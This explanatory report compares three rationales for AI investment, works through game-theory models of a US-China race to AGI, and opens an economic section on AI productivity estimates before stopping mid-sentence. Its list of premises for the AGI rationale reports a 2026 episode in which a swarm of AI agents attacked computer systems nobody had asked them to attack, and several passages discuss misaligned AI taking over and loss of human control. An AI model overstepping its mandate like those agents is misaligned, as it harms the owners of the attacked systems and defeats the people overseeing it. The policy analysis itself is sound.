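# Rationales for AI investment: artificial general intelligence, economic deployment and rivalry with China

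## What the three rationales claim and assume

Artificial intelligence (AI) investment is the money that companies, lenders, shareholders and governments put into building AI systems and the data centres that run them. A data centre is a building full of specialised chips, with the power and cooling they need. AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use the chips to train a model, which means using very large amounts of data to adjust its billions of internal settings, and then to run it for customers. Cloud companies own data centres and rent out their computing power. Google, Microsoft and Amazon hold more than half of the worldwide cloud market, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Chipmakers such as Nvidia spend money on designing and producing the hardware.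 Governments fund research, buy AI for their armed forces and offices, and sometimes take a stake in a company, as the United States did in the chipmaker Intel.

Technology companies are spending so much that they have to explain why. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan between $720 billion and $740 billion of capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) in 2026. Not all of that is for AI, but AI accounts for the recent growth. Much of the income that would justify the spending lies in the future. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, fell within a year from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. In October 2026 Google's parent, Alphabet, lost about $500 billion of market value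 in a day after missing profit and revenue forecasts, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Shareholders can sell, lenders can ask for higher interest, and governments can refuse building permits, power connections or export licences. They all want a reason for the spending, and three reasons recur: human-level AI may be close, today's AI will make the economy more productive, and the United States must not fall behind China.

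Railways and the internet also drew capital because people expected them to change the economy, though AI spending is higher than spending on either, according to Tuoi Tre News' *AI's race to transform the world before the money runs out* (2026). The current boom began with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build human-level AI, and in 2025 the White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a philosophical critique of such policies, quotes both documents.

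### Terms

Compute is the computing power, mainly advanced chips, that developers use to train and run AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, public bodies and countries, and it can lag invention by decades.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all cognitive work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, and the value of an investment depends on which one a system meets. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for systems that can automate most of the tasks people perform. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers "powerful AI" and describes it as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". A system that met only the first definition would be worth roughly the wages for the work it took over. One that met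 Amodei's would also produce new science and new weapons. An investor who expects the system Amodei describes could end up owning one that meets only the first definition.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers still use the word in this sense. According to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an executive order in September 2026 replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so an American official who uses the phrase may mean an ordinary chatbot.

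A timeline is an estimate of when AGI, or some other stated level of capability, will arrive. Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then speeds the research further. First-mover advantage is what the first to reach a capability gains over those who reach it later. A decisive advantage is a first-mover advantage, military or economic, that is so large or self-reinforcing that rivals cannot undo it. Export controls are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or other technology abroad.

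### The AGI rationale

Its supporters reason roughly as a buyer of a very valuable option would. Let $p$ be the probability that AGI arrives in time to matter, $V$ its value, $s$ the share of that value the investor keeps, and $C$ the cost. The investment pays, on average, if

$$p \times s \times V > C$$

Anthropic has put its potential market at $30 trillion, a figure that Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, cites with some scorn. If $V$ is that figure and $C$ is $1 trillion, an investor who keeps a tenth of the value breaks even at a one-in-three chance of AGI. One who keeps half needs a chance of only about 7 percent. So the argument can hold despite considerable doubt about timelines, but it is just as sensitive to $s$, the share of the value the investor keeps, which gets much less discussion. The argument needs five premises.

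1. AGI is likely within a few years, and more compute is the main thing it requires. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of 2026, expects powerful AI if the scaling laws hold for another year or two. These are the observed regularities by which models' general ability rises with the computing power behind them. Several published forecasts are near enough for the calendar to test them. An earlier warning would be capability gains that flatten while compute keeps growing.
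2. AGI would be worth far more than it costs. It would substitute for expensive labour and accelerate research. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the hope is that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. The premise would be in trouble if models matched experts at cognitive work and output barely moved, because something else was the bottleneck. Amodei himself supplies a candidate: a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and he expects a flood of AI-designed drugs to jam it unless regulators reform.
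3. AI will speed up AI research, so that delay is costly. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that this had been the main driver of drastically faster progress since about that summer. Contrary evidence would be laboratories that hand most of their research to AI and still improve their models at the old pace, held back by chips, energy or the time experiments take.
4. Those who pay early will keep a large share of the value. An Anthropic pitch to investors, which Amadori and colleagues quote, predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Cheap imitation tells against this, and there is already some. Airbnb runs customer service on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba whose weights (the trained settings) anyone may download, as CSIS notes.
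5. Developers can keep such systems under control. If more capable models kept acting against instructions in ways that training did not remove, this would look false. Amodei takes one episode of 2026 as a warning: a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He still thinks safe construction possible, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

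If all five premises are true, it follows that investors should invest more and do so now, since a late entrant gets a smaller $s$. The fourth premise is needed to get from a forecast about technology to advice for shareholders, because AGI could arrive on schedule, transform medicine and still return very little to the people who financed it.

### The deployment rationale

The economic deployment rationale does not depend on AGI. François Chollet, an AI researcher quoted by Amadori and colleagues, has long held that scaling up current methods will not produce general intelligence, but that using them to automate more and more tasks is economically valuable. CSIS describes similar reasoning behind China's industrial strategy, in which models fitted to particular commercial needs should bring returns sooner than frontier models, even if China's best models and chips lag. Several Americans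 want the United States to put more emphasis on deployment too. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Selina Xu argue that AGI has distracted American firms. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, asks whether the United States is racing towards the wrong goal.

1. AI already does useful work for less than the alternative costs. Customers who left once prices covered the full cost of running the models would be evidence against it.
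2. Its use can spread well beyond technology companies. The thing to watch is depth, since a firm where a few employees sometimes consult a chatbot counts as a user in many surveys. Adoption that stalled at that level, or stayed in a handful of industries, would count heavily against the premise.
3. Wide use raises output per hour of work across the economy, as electricity and microchips did. That comparison comes from the investor Marc Andreessen. Firms reorganise slowly, so a year or two of flat statistics would prove little. Many years in which heavy users of AI grew no more productive than light users would prove a lot.
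4. The capacity that companies are building will earn back its cost before it wears out. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply. That is relevant but weaker than it sounds, because a product sold below cost can also run short. Idle data centres, falling rents for chips and accounting write-downs would point the other way.
5. Early users pull ahead. CSIS suggests that a country which gains productivity sooner can put the proceeds into better models and infrastructure. The contrary finding would be latecomers who catch up quickly by buying next year's better and cheaper tools.

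In this conclusion, "more" investment includes chips, software that fits a model to a hospital or a factory, staff retraining and electricity. The case for investing "sooner" is weaker because only the fifth premise supports it, and a firm that doubts that premise can reasonably wait.

### The rivalry rationale

According to *Against racing to AGI*, Altman, who heads OpenAI, and Amodei both say that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. The same argument appears in narrower disputes. OpenAI, for example, has opposed rules on the use of copyrighted material, arguing that they would hurt American prospects against China.

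The rationale based on rivalry with China has two versions. The strong version holds that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive advantage, and it assumes that superintelligence is near. The modest version, which does not need that assumption, holds that AI is one important technology among others and that a country in a tense contest should not fall behind in it.

1. A lead in AI becomes military and economic power. Amodei imagines 100 million artificial geniuses, with 10 million each on military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and so on. He compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing marines of the Second World War. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, finds this "more asserted than demonstrated" and asks why manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances drop out of the picture. A country that held the better models for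 years, without any visible gain in weapons, cyber operations or industry, would bear Bauschard out.
2. The lead lasts long enough to use. In the strong version it grows by itself, because the leader's AI does the leader's research, and a start of mere months could settle the matter. Rivals who repeatedly closed the gap would count against this. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist whom Sweet (2026), in *Who'll win AI race?*, interviewed, expects being first to matter only in some areas.
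3. China would take the lead if the United States slowed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds Chinese developers competing along other lines. Supporters have a fair reply, which is that a follower need not be sprinting to overtake someone who has stopped. Better evidence against the premise would be Chinese progress that slowed whenever American progress did, because it depended on copying.
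4. A Chinese lead would be worse for the world than an American one. Amodei's reason is that powerful AI may make autocratic repression permanent. This is partly a judgement of value, which no observation settles. The factual part is that American institutions would restrain whoever held the power, and an American government or company using AI to get round courts and elections would undermine it.
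5. American investment widens the gap. It might instead provoke China into matching it, which is what Rendall and colleagues fear. Chinese spending that jumped after each large American announcement would suggest that they are right.

The conclusion is that investors should invest more and sooner, and that the government should support them with permits, electricity, public money or lighter regulation. The call for support makes the rationale attractive to companies, since the government would bear some of the cost.

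### The three side by side

| | AGI rationale | Deployment rationale | Rivalry rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | AGI within a few years | Gains now, building up over a decade or more | Strong version: a few years. Modest version: open-ended |
| Expected benefit | Automation of most cognitive work, faster science | Higher productivity and profits | Security, and influence over how the world uses AI |
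| Who receives it | First the owners of the leading developers, then perhaps everyone | Firms that adopt AI, their customers, suppliers of compute | The United States and its allies |
| Main risk | Loss of control of AI, or a very large bet on a late arrival | Overbuilding, weak returns, lost jobs | A race that erodes safety or leads to conflict |
| What counts as winning | Building AGI early, controlling it and keeping a share of its value | Wide and profitable use | Staying ahead of China |
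| Policy that follows | Money and power for frontier research, with safety tests | Help for adoption, training and open markets | Export controls, subsidies, fast permits |

### Where they support one another

The prospect of AGI makes the rivalry more serious. Few people would compare AI to nuclear weapons if they expected it only to improve office software. The rivalry in turn gives AGI developers a case for government support that an ordinary technology company lacks. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a critical study of how promises about AGI attract resources, gives the example of Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure project backed by large technology companies, endorsed by President Trump and justified by the need to stay competitive.

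Sales of today's models fund research on the next ones and give lenders revenue to lend against. Deployment also partly insures against AGI arriving late, because data centres built for AGI can serve ordinary customers instead. But CSIS warns that the United States is optimising for one path, which depends on high-end chips, enormous data centres and continued scaling, and a country that mainly wanted to spread existing AI would have chosen a different mix of investments.

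The three rationales overlap too much to count as independent supports for the same conclusion. The strong version of the rivalry rationale depends on the AGI rationale's timeline and its assumption of recursive self-improvement, so evidence that AGI is distant weakens both. The deployment rationale and the modest version of the rivalry rationale would remain, but they justify a smaller and less urgent programme.

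### Where they conflict

The clash is clearest over chip exports. Selling advanced chips to a rival is foolish at almost any price if AGI is near, because compute is then the scarce ingredient of future power. If AGI is distant or impossible, chips are closer to an ordinary export, and selling them widely earns money for research and ties foreign customers to American technology. Amodei attacks this second view, arguing that the instinct to "diffuse our technology stack around the world" treats AI as one more instrument of trade policy, when in his view it changes the whole strategic situation. Someone who expected AGI soon and still wanted wide chip sales to China would need a further argument, for instance that export controls do not work.

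The conflict over speed is more fundamental because it arises within the AGI rationale itself. The inequality above includes the investor's costs but leaves out harm to everyone else. Let $q$ be the probability of a catastrophe and $L$ the loss it would bring. A government acting for the public would then compare $p \times V$ with $C + q \times L$, and a large enough $q \times L$ is a reason to slow down, however valuable AGI may be. Amadori and colleagues report that Amodei himself puts the probability of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation, including one caused by misuse, at between 10 and 25 percent. Rivalry is a reason not to slow down, since China may catch up while developers spend time on safety.

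Semafor summarised an earlier Amodei essay as a call for democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, tries to make this workable by slowing development without stopping it, seeking co-operation with China on safety, and keeping the export controls. The proposal assumes that a lead gives democracies time to be cautious, which is true only while the lead is longer than the delay or while China slows too. President Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

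A third conflict, over price, gets less attention. Deployment does the most good when AI is cheap and many suppliers compete, but investors in AGI need a few suppliers that can charge enough to recover the investment. A hospital benefits from a freely downloadable model that nearly matches frontier models, but such a model makes it harder for those who financed the frontier models to recover their money.

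### A different division: dominance, extinction and replacement

Amadori and colleagues work at the AI company Conjecture and at ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. They divide the field differently, sorting expert statements by what the speaker expects AI to do to the world. Under the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence gains enough power over all others to disarm them with little effort. Under the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control of superintelligence and dies out or becomes permanently powerless. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over some or most human tasks, bringing large benefits and serious disruption, but states and economies remain recognisable.

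Dominance corresponds to the strong version of the rivalry rationale, and replacement covers the deployment rationale. Extinction has no counterpart because it is a reason not to invest, and this gap is the main thing the comparison with the doctrines shows. Believers in dominance and extinction agree on nearly everything, including that superintelligence is possible, that it may come soon and that AI will accelerate its own development. They disagree about whether the operators can keep control. In the rationales, that disagreement appears only as the fifth premise in the AGI list, where a reader could easily miss it.

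The AGI rationale, by contrast, fits more than one doctrine. A believer in dominance may hold it, and so may someone who expects AI to do most jobs while countries and markets carry on. Amadori and colleagues place the optimistic essays of Altman and Amodei under replacement, though both men predict dramatic progress within a few years. They also cite Amodei's views on export controls under dominance and his estimate of the risk of catastrophe under extinction. They acknowledge such hedging, which is not a serious fault in a scheme that sorts beliefs. But we can't tell from someone's doctrine which argument they will make to a shareholder and which to a senator.

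The doctrines also include almost nothing about money. A believer in any of the three could take either side on whether customers will pay, whether data centres will earn back their cost and whether early investors will keep the gains. The modest version of rivalry also fits none of the categories. Amadori and colleagues discuss it only in their conclusion, where they worry that governments which dismiss superintelligence will still treat AI as a standard technological race, and so see no need for the kind of international co-ordination that nuclear weapons receive.

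## Game-theory models of a race to AGI

Supporters of the strong version of the rivalry rationale often add that even a government that fears AGI should build it quickly, because its rival will build it anyway. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can test whether that conclusion follows. A modeller lists the players, the choices open to each, and the payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values each outcome. The modeller then finds the Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices where no player would gain by changing only their own choice.

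The payoffs in these models are assumptions. A modeller who assumes that second place is ruinous and accidents are rare will find that racing is rational, but that result is not evidence that second place is ruinous. Modellers can still use the model to calculate how bad second place, or an accident, would have to be for the conclusion to change.

The later models build on *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In it, teams compete to build a powerful AI first, and each decides how many precautions to take, knowing that precautions slow it down. The chance of disaster depends on the teams' ability, their enmity (how much each would mind another's victory) and what they know about one another. Knowing more can raise that chance, because a team that knows how close the race is also knows how much safety it must give up to win. In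 *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) note as a limitation that the 2016 model never treats a disaster as worse than defeat by a bitter enemy.

### RAND's two-country model

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both stay silent than if they both betray. Two mathematicians at RAND, a non-profit American research organisation, devised the game in 1950. In the RAND paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask when a race to AGI has the same structure.

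The model has two identical countries. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country will build AGI. It receives $A$, and the other receives $B$, which is smaller but still positive because AGI spreads. Countries that make the same choice have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the baseline country's chance falls to $x$, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost $c$, which represents the added danger of accidents, misuse and war.

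| | Rival: baseline | Rival: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Own choice: baseline** | $0.5A + 0.5B$ | $xA + (1-x)B - c$ |
| **Own choice: accelerated** | $(1-x)A + xB - c$ | $0.5A + 0.5B - c$ |

Suppose that the rival keeps to baseline. Accelerating is better if

$$(1-x)A + xB - c > 0.5A + 0.5B,$$

which simplifies to

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c.$$

The left side is the extra chance of coming first, multiplied by how much better first place is than second. If the rival accelerates, both payoffs are reduced by $c$, so it cancels and the condition becomes $(0.5-x)(A-B) > 0$, which is true whenever first place is better than second. So a country should accelerate whatever its rival does if $(0.5-x)(A-B)$ exceeds $c$. Both then accelerate, and each ends up worse off by $c$ than if both had kept to baseline.

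Some made-up numbers show the difference $c$ makes. Let $A = 100$, $B = 20$ and $x = 0.25$, so that $(0.5-x)(A-B)$ is 20.

| Payoff to one country (illustrative) | $c = 10$ | $c = 30$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| Its rival accelerates alone | 30 | 10 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

When $c$ is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. It gets 70 rather than 60 if the rival holds back, and 50 rather than 30 if the rival accelerates. Both therefore accelerate and get 50, although each would get 60 if both held back. When $c$ is 30, a country whose rival holds back gets 50 by accelerating and 60 by holding back, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. Mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium, because a country whose rival accelerates gets 30 by accelerating and 10 by holding back. Abraham and colleagues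 call this a co-ordination game. Each country wants to do what the other does, and both would rather hold back together.

How much trust does that take? Accelerating always gains a country 20 through its better chance of being first. It adds the cost $c$ only if the rival would otherwise have held back, because the danger is there already if the rival is accelerating. If $h$ is the probability that the rival will hold back, restraint is therefore the better choice when

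$$h > \frac{(0.5-x)(A-B)}{c}.$$

A country needs to be at least two-thirds sure of its rival when $c$ is 30, but only one-fifth sure when $c$ is 100.

The model makes racing more attractive by assuming that both countries lose $c$ as soon as either accelerates, even if the careful one reaches AGI first. A country that holds back while its rival hurries therefore gains no safety. If the countries lost $c$ only when the winner had accelerated, holding back would sometimes make sense even against a racing rival. With the same values of $A$, $B$ and $x$, this would happen once $c$ passed 80. Other assumptions could shift the result in either direction. Abraham and colleagues mention that followers may gain by learning from the leader, which would shrink $A - B$, and that the two governments may not see the same risks.

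### When the countries choose repeatedly

Governments revise their plans, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose round after round. Let $g$ be the chance that AGI arrives in a given round, which ends the game. Until then each country collects returns from ordinary AI progress: $R_b$ if both keep to baseline, $R_a$ if both accelerate, and $R_s$ for a country that accelerates alone. If each country fixes its strategy for good at the start, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

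$$\frac{g}{1-g}\big[(0.5-x)(A-B) - c\big] < R_b - R_s.$$

In the trap above, the bracketed term is 10. If AGI has a one in ten chance of arriving each round, a country must earn about 1.1 more per round from restraint than from accelerating alone. If the chance is one in two, it must earn 10 more. This requirement is hard to meet, because a country that accelerates alone would normally expect to earn more from its AI before AGI arrives than one that holds back.

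Restraint does better when countries can punish. Under a strategy that game theorists call a grim trigger, each country keeps to baseline until the other accelerates, and then accelerates for ever. Restraint now holds if

$$c + \frac{1-g}{g}(R_b - R_a) > g(0.5-x)(A-B) + (1-g)(R_s - R_a).$$

If ordinary returns are the same whatever the countries do, this condition simplifies to $c > g(0.5-x)(A-B)$. The countries can then escape even the trap with $c$ at 10 if the chance of AGI in any one round is below a half, because a country that cheats gets a head start for only one round but permanently brings on the extra danger.

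A round is in effect the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond. If that takes a month and AGI is ten years off, restraint should be fairly easy to sustain, but if it takes two years and AGI may be two years off, countries again have an incentive to race. The short timelines in the AGI rationale therefore make co-operation harder as well as more urgent.

### The objection that catastrophe is shared

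A model of the race easily produces a prisoner's dilemma if its payoffs leave out catastrophe. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives each country a payoff equal to its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Slowing down for safety can then only lower a country's payoff, so both countries cut safety to the minimum. The paper justifies this payoff on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended) is a future one.

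Critics answer that a catastrophe would strike the country that built the AI along with everyone else. As before, $V$ is the value of AGI and $L$ the cost of a catastrophe, while $q$ is now the chance that whoever builds AGI causes one. If nobody builds, both countries get zero. A country that builds while its rival abstains expects $(1-q)V - qL$, which is below zero when

$$q > \frac{V}{V+L}.$$

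If a catastrophe is four times as bad as winning is good, building alone is worse than mutual abstention when the risk of catastrophe is above 20 percent. If it is nineteen times as bad, the threshold is 5 percent. Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or settle for a hare alone. The threshold does not depend on how bad losing would be. Fear of losing is therefore no reason to break a pause that the rival is keeping, though it is a reason to worry about whether the rival is keeping it.

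Abraham and colleagues derive the same change of game as RAND once $c$ is large enough. Both sides can accept the algebra, but they disagree about how much expected catastrophe to subtract from the payoff to a country that accelerates while its rival holds back. Restraint breaks down if that payoff is higher than the payoff from mutual restraint.

"Holding back" also means different things in the two models. In RAND's model AGI arrives anyway, so $c$ covers only the danger added by rushing, whereas in the abstention game nobody builds AGI, so $q$ covers the whole danger. A government could consistently believe that AGI is very dangerous and that rushing makes it only slightly more so. It would then favour a ban but would race if it could not get one.

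Roussel and colleagues combine some of these features. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause, and a win by a racing state carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. In a winner-take-all contest between equals with low technological uncertainty, their formulas imply that each state should race if it considers the harm of a catastrophe to be less than about 1.6 times the benefit of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each should pause if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9 times, each should pause even if the other races.

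These thresholds are low partly because the model assumes that a paused state can still win later with no risk of catastrophe, which favors pausing. In the model, the leader and the follower also have different incentives. If the leader would win an even contest 88 percent of the time and a catastrophe counts as twice the benefit of winning, the leader should pause and the follower should race. An American government that believes it is well ahead therefore cannot assume that China has the same good reasons for caution.

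### Why rivals might deploy early anyway

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker result. In finance theory, a firm should normally delay an irreversible investment while its value is uncertain, because waiting lets it avoid an expensive mistake. Tan argues that this protection disappears in a race to AGI, because a follower that waits still suffers if the leader's AGI goes wrong.

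Let $I$ be the cost of deployment, and suppose that the winner takes the whole prize. The leader expects $(1-q)V - qL - I$, and the follower expects $-qL$. Leading beats following when

$$V > \frac{I}{1-q},$$

and $L$ has vanished, because both sides bear it. Leading is worth more than nothing only when

$$V > \frac{I + qL}{1-q}.$$

With illustrative values of $I = 10$, $q = 0.5$ and $L = 100$, these thresholds are 20 and 120. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region", where a country deploys AGI although it expects to lose by doing so. A worse catastrophe widens this region, since doubling $L$ raises the upper threshold to 220 and leaves the lower one at 20.

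The result depends heavily on what the rival will do. If $V$ is 60, leading is worth −30 and following −50, so a country that must do one or the other should lead. But both countries would do better if neither deployed, because each would then get zero. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given, arguing that the race is already under way, whereas Abraham and colleagues treat it as a choice. The same cancellation appears in their model when the rival accelerates. The claim that danger cannot deter acceleration therefore depends on the rival already being committed to it. Tan models AGI's value as changing randomly over time but compares payoffs only at the moment of deployment, so volatility affects neither threshold and the model does not include the value of waiting.

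Tan's account of well-meaning developers is more persuasive. Suppose a developer thinks its own AGI would cause a catastrophe with probability 0.4 and a rival's with probability 0.6. It then has an additional reason to deploy first, worth $L \times (0.6 - 0.4)$. Because this reason grows with $L$, the people most afraid of AGI may race hardest if they also distrust everyone else's precautions. Tan gives Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk as examples.

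The remedies in the model change the payoffs. A developer could post a large deposit in advance and forfeit it for deploying without a safety certificate. For complete deterrence, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe, which Tan admits nobody could post. Countries could instead agree to share the prize. In the numerical example, promising the follower about 45 percent of it would close the suicide region. Such a deal might be hard to negotiate because each government's main worry is that the other will have AGI.

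### Sabotage

Countries can also try to slow each other down. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma where co-operation would produce the most economic growth but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, repeated play, and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the situation less stable. Repeated play encourages restraint in Abraham and colleagues' model but discourages it in Root's. Co-operation becomes possible when Root includes dangers that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of AGI to others. Sabotage directly threatens investors because it destroys what their money has bought.

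Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose keeping the peace through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a scheme modelled on nuclear deterrence in which rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. If every state expects this, none makes the bid. *Against racing to AGI* considers the scheme seriously but reaches no verdict. The scheme could buy time for safety work, but data centres may become so well protected against hackers and spies that only missiles would stop a project, and a government might fire them on a mistaken guess about what a building contained. Better algorithms would also let developers make progress without enormous data centres to attack.

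Rendall and colleagues doubt that either power would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looked harmless, but they think war would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr suggests relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

### The case against racing

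*Against racing to AGI* concedes much to its opponents, including that AGI may come soon and may give whoever controls it a decisive advantage. It then changes three payoffs to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. At the start, racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. The paper lowers mutual racing to 1 to reflect the dangers of a race, lowers racing alone to 3 to reflect doubts about decisive advantage, and raises mutual restraint to 5 to reflect the benefits of co-operation.

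The payoffs only rank the outcomes. Lowering the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 does not change any player's best choice, and the game remains a prisoner's dilemma with a worse outcome. The dangers would affect the decision only if they also lowered the payoff for racing alone. They probably would, since a badly built AGI threatens its builder with or without a competitor. As the tables stand, though, the argument depends on doubts about decisive advantage and on faith in co-operation.

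The dangers include takeover by misaligned AGI, deliberate misuse, preventive war, a series of disruptions that together break down society, and a gradual transfer of power to obedient AI systems. Technical alignment research addresses only takeover. The other dangers require laws, treaties and institutions, and a race would take away the time needed to develop them.

A race would also weaken technical safety work. If developers move twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous capabilities are of little use if competition keeps developers from stopping when a model fails them. The paper partly accepts the argument, made by supporters of speed, that more capable models are better subjects for safety research and can do some of it themselves. But such models are unlikely to produce a treaty between Washington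 and Beijing.

On decisive advantage, the paper suggests that a small lead may not be enough. A country might dominate a rival fifteen steps behind it and still be unable to dominate one that is a single step behind. The laggard could also steal the leading model or attack the data centre that runs it. Very fast self-improvement might create a larger gap, though it would also make it more likely that no human being controlled the result. (Whether an economic lead would last is a separate matter.)

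*Against racing to AGI* takes no position on the case in which the rival is certain to race, where Tan's argument is strongest. It argues that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes the rival more likely to do so. How well this answers Tan depends on what China is actually doing.

Rendall and colleagues describe three risks of a race to AGI. The United States might start a race and lose it. The race might cause a war, because nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, so each side could enter a crisis believing it was stronger. Humanity might also lose control of superintelligence, in which case neither country would win.

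Rendall and colleagues also answer the most attractive argument for racing, which Leopold Aschenbrenner made in 2024. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build a comfortable lead and then use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan requires China not to attack while the lead grows, and the American government to want to use the lead for safety once it has it. They see little sign that the Trump administration would want to. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator at home. These are strong objections to a plan that depends on everyone behaving well, but co-operation also requires a fair amount of good behaviour.

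Sarah Kreps argues in an essay for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that accelerating AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable. Rendall and colleagues also concede that AGI might help to monitor arms-control agreements and reduce the misjudgements that lead to war.

### Whether anyone could verify restraint

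The most practical reply to the case against racing is that a country cannot easily tell whether its rival is holding back. Abraham and colleagues accept that co-operation needs reliable verification, since a country will want to accelerate if it believes its rival is accelerating, and cannot punish violations it doesn't detect. Large clusters of chips are fairly easy to monitor at present, but inspecting them may expose commercial or military secrets. Rendall and colleagues also expect better algorithms eventually to let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so an agreement that is enforceable now may not remain so.

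Tan argues that good monitoring can also be dangerous. Inspections reassure both countries while they are far from AGI, but once inspections reveal that one is close, the other may rush out an unsafe system before it loses for good. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found in 2016 that information about rivals' progress can increase the danger. Tan proposes combining inspections with a shared prize.

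Verification does not have to be perfect, however. In RAND's one-shot game, a country should hold back when the chance that its rival is doing so exceeds $(0.5-x)(A-B)/c$, a threshold that falls as the danger rises. A government that demands near-certainty before agreeing to restraint is therefore assuming that the added danger of haste only slightly outweighs the value of coming first. That may be right, but the government would have to defend it as a judgement about AI, and the fact that inspectors can miss things does not support it. Proposals for restraint differ greatly in what inspectors would have to find.

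## Economic models of AI growth and lasting leads

In the race models, the modeller assumes a value for coming first and a penalty for coming second. Economists have tried to work out how large these could be by estimating how much AI could add to output and whether a country that gets ahead would stay ahead.

### Adding up the tasks

The lowest estimates come from economists who divide the economy into tasks, such as drafting a contract or stacking a shelf, and count the ones that AI could do more cheaply. They calculate the gain in total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by multiplying four numbers: the share of output from tasks exposed to AI, the fraction of those tasks worth automating, the labour cost that AI saves on them, and labour's share of their total cost.

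*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, used this method and remains the standard low estimate. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) updated it for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania. The inputs below are rounded and use the same labour share for both papers.

| | Acemoglu | Arnon |
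|---|---|---|
| Share of output exposed to AI | 20% | 40% |
| Fraction of exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 23% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 25% |
| Labour's share of cost | 55% | 55% |
| Gain in TFP (all four multiplied) | 0.7% | 1.3% |

Acemoglu's 0.7 percent is the gain over a whole decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Both economists use the same set of task ratings, but Arnon's figure is twice as large, mainly because it includes tasks where AI could do between 50 and 90 percent of the work, which Acemoglu leaves out. Arnon also expects the savings to grow and the exposed industries to expand. In Arnon's projection, the American economy is 1.5 percent larger in 2035 than it would be without AI, and 3.7 percent larger in 2075. The boost to annual growth peaks at about 0.2 percentage points in the early 2030s and then mostly disappears, because the firms that can profit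 from AI have already adopted it.

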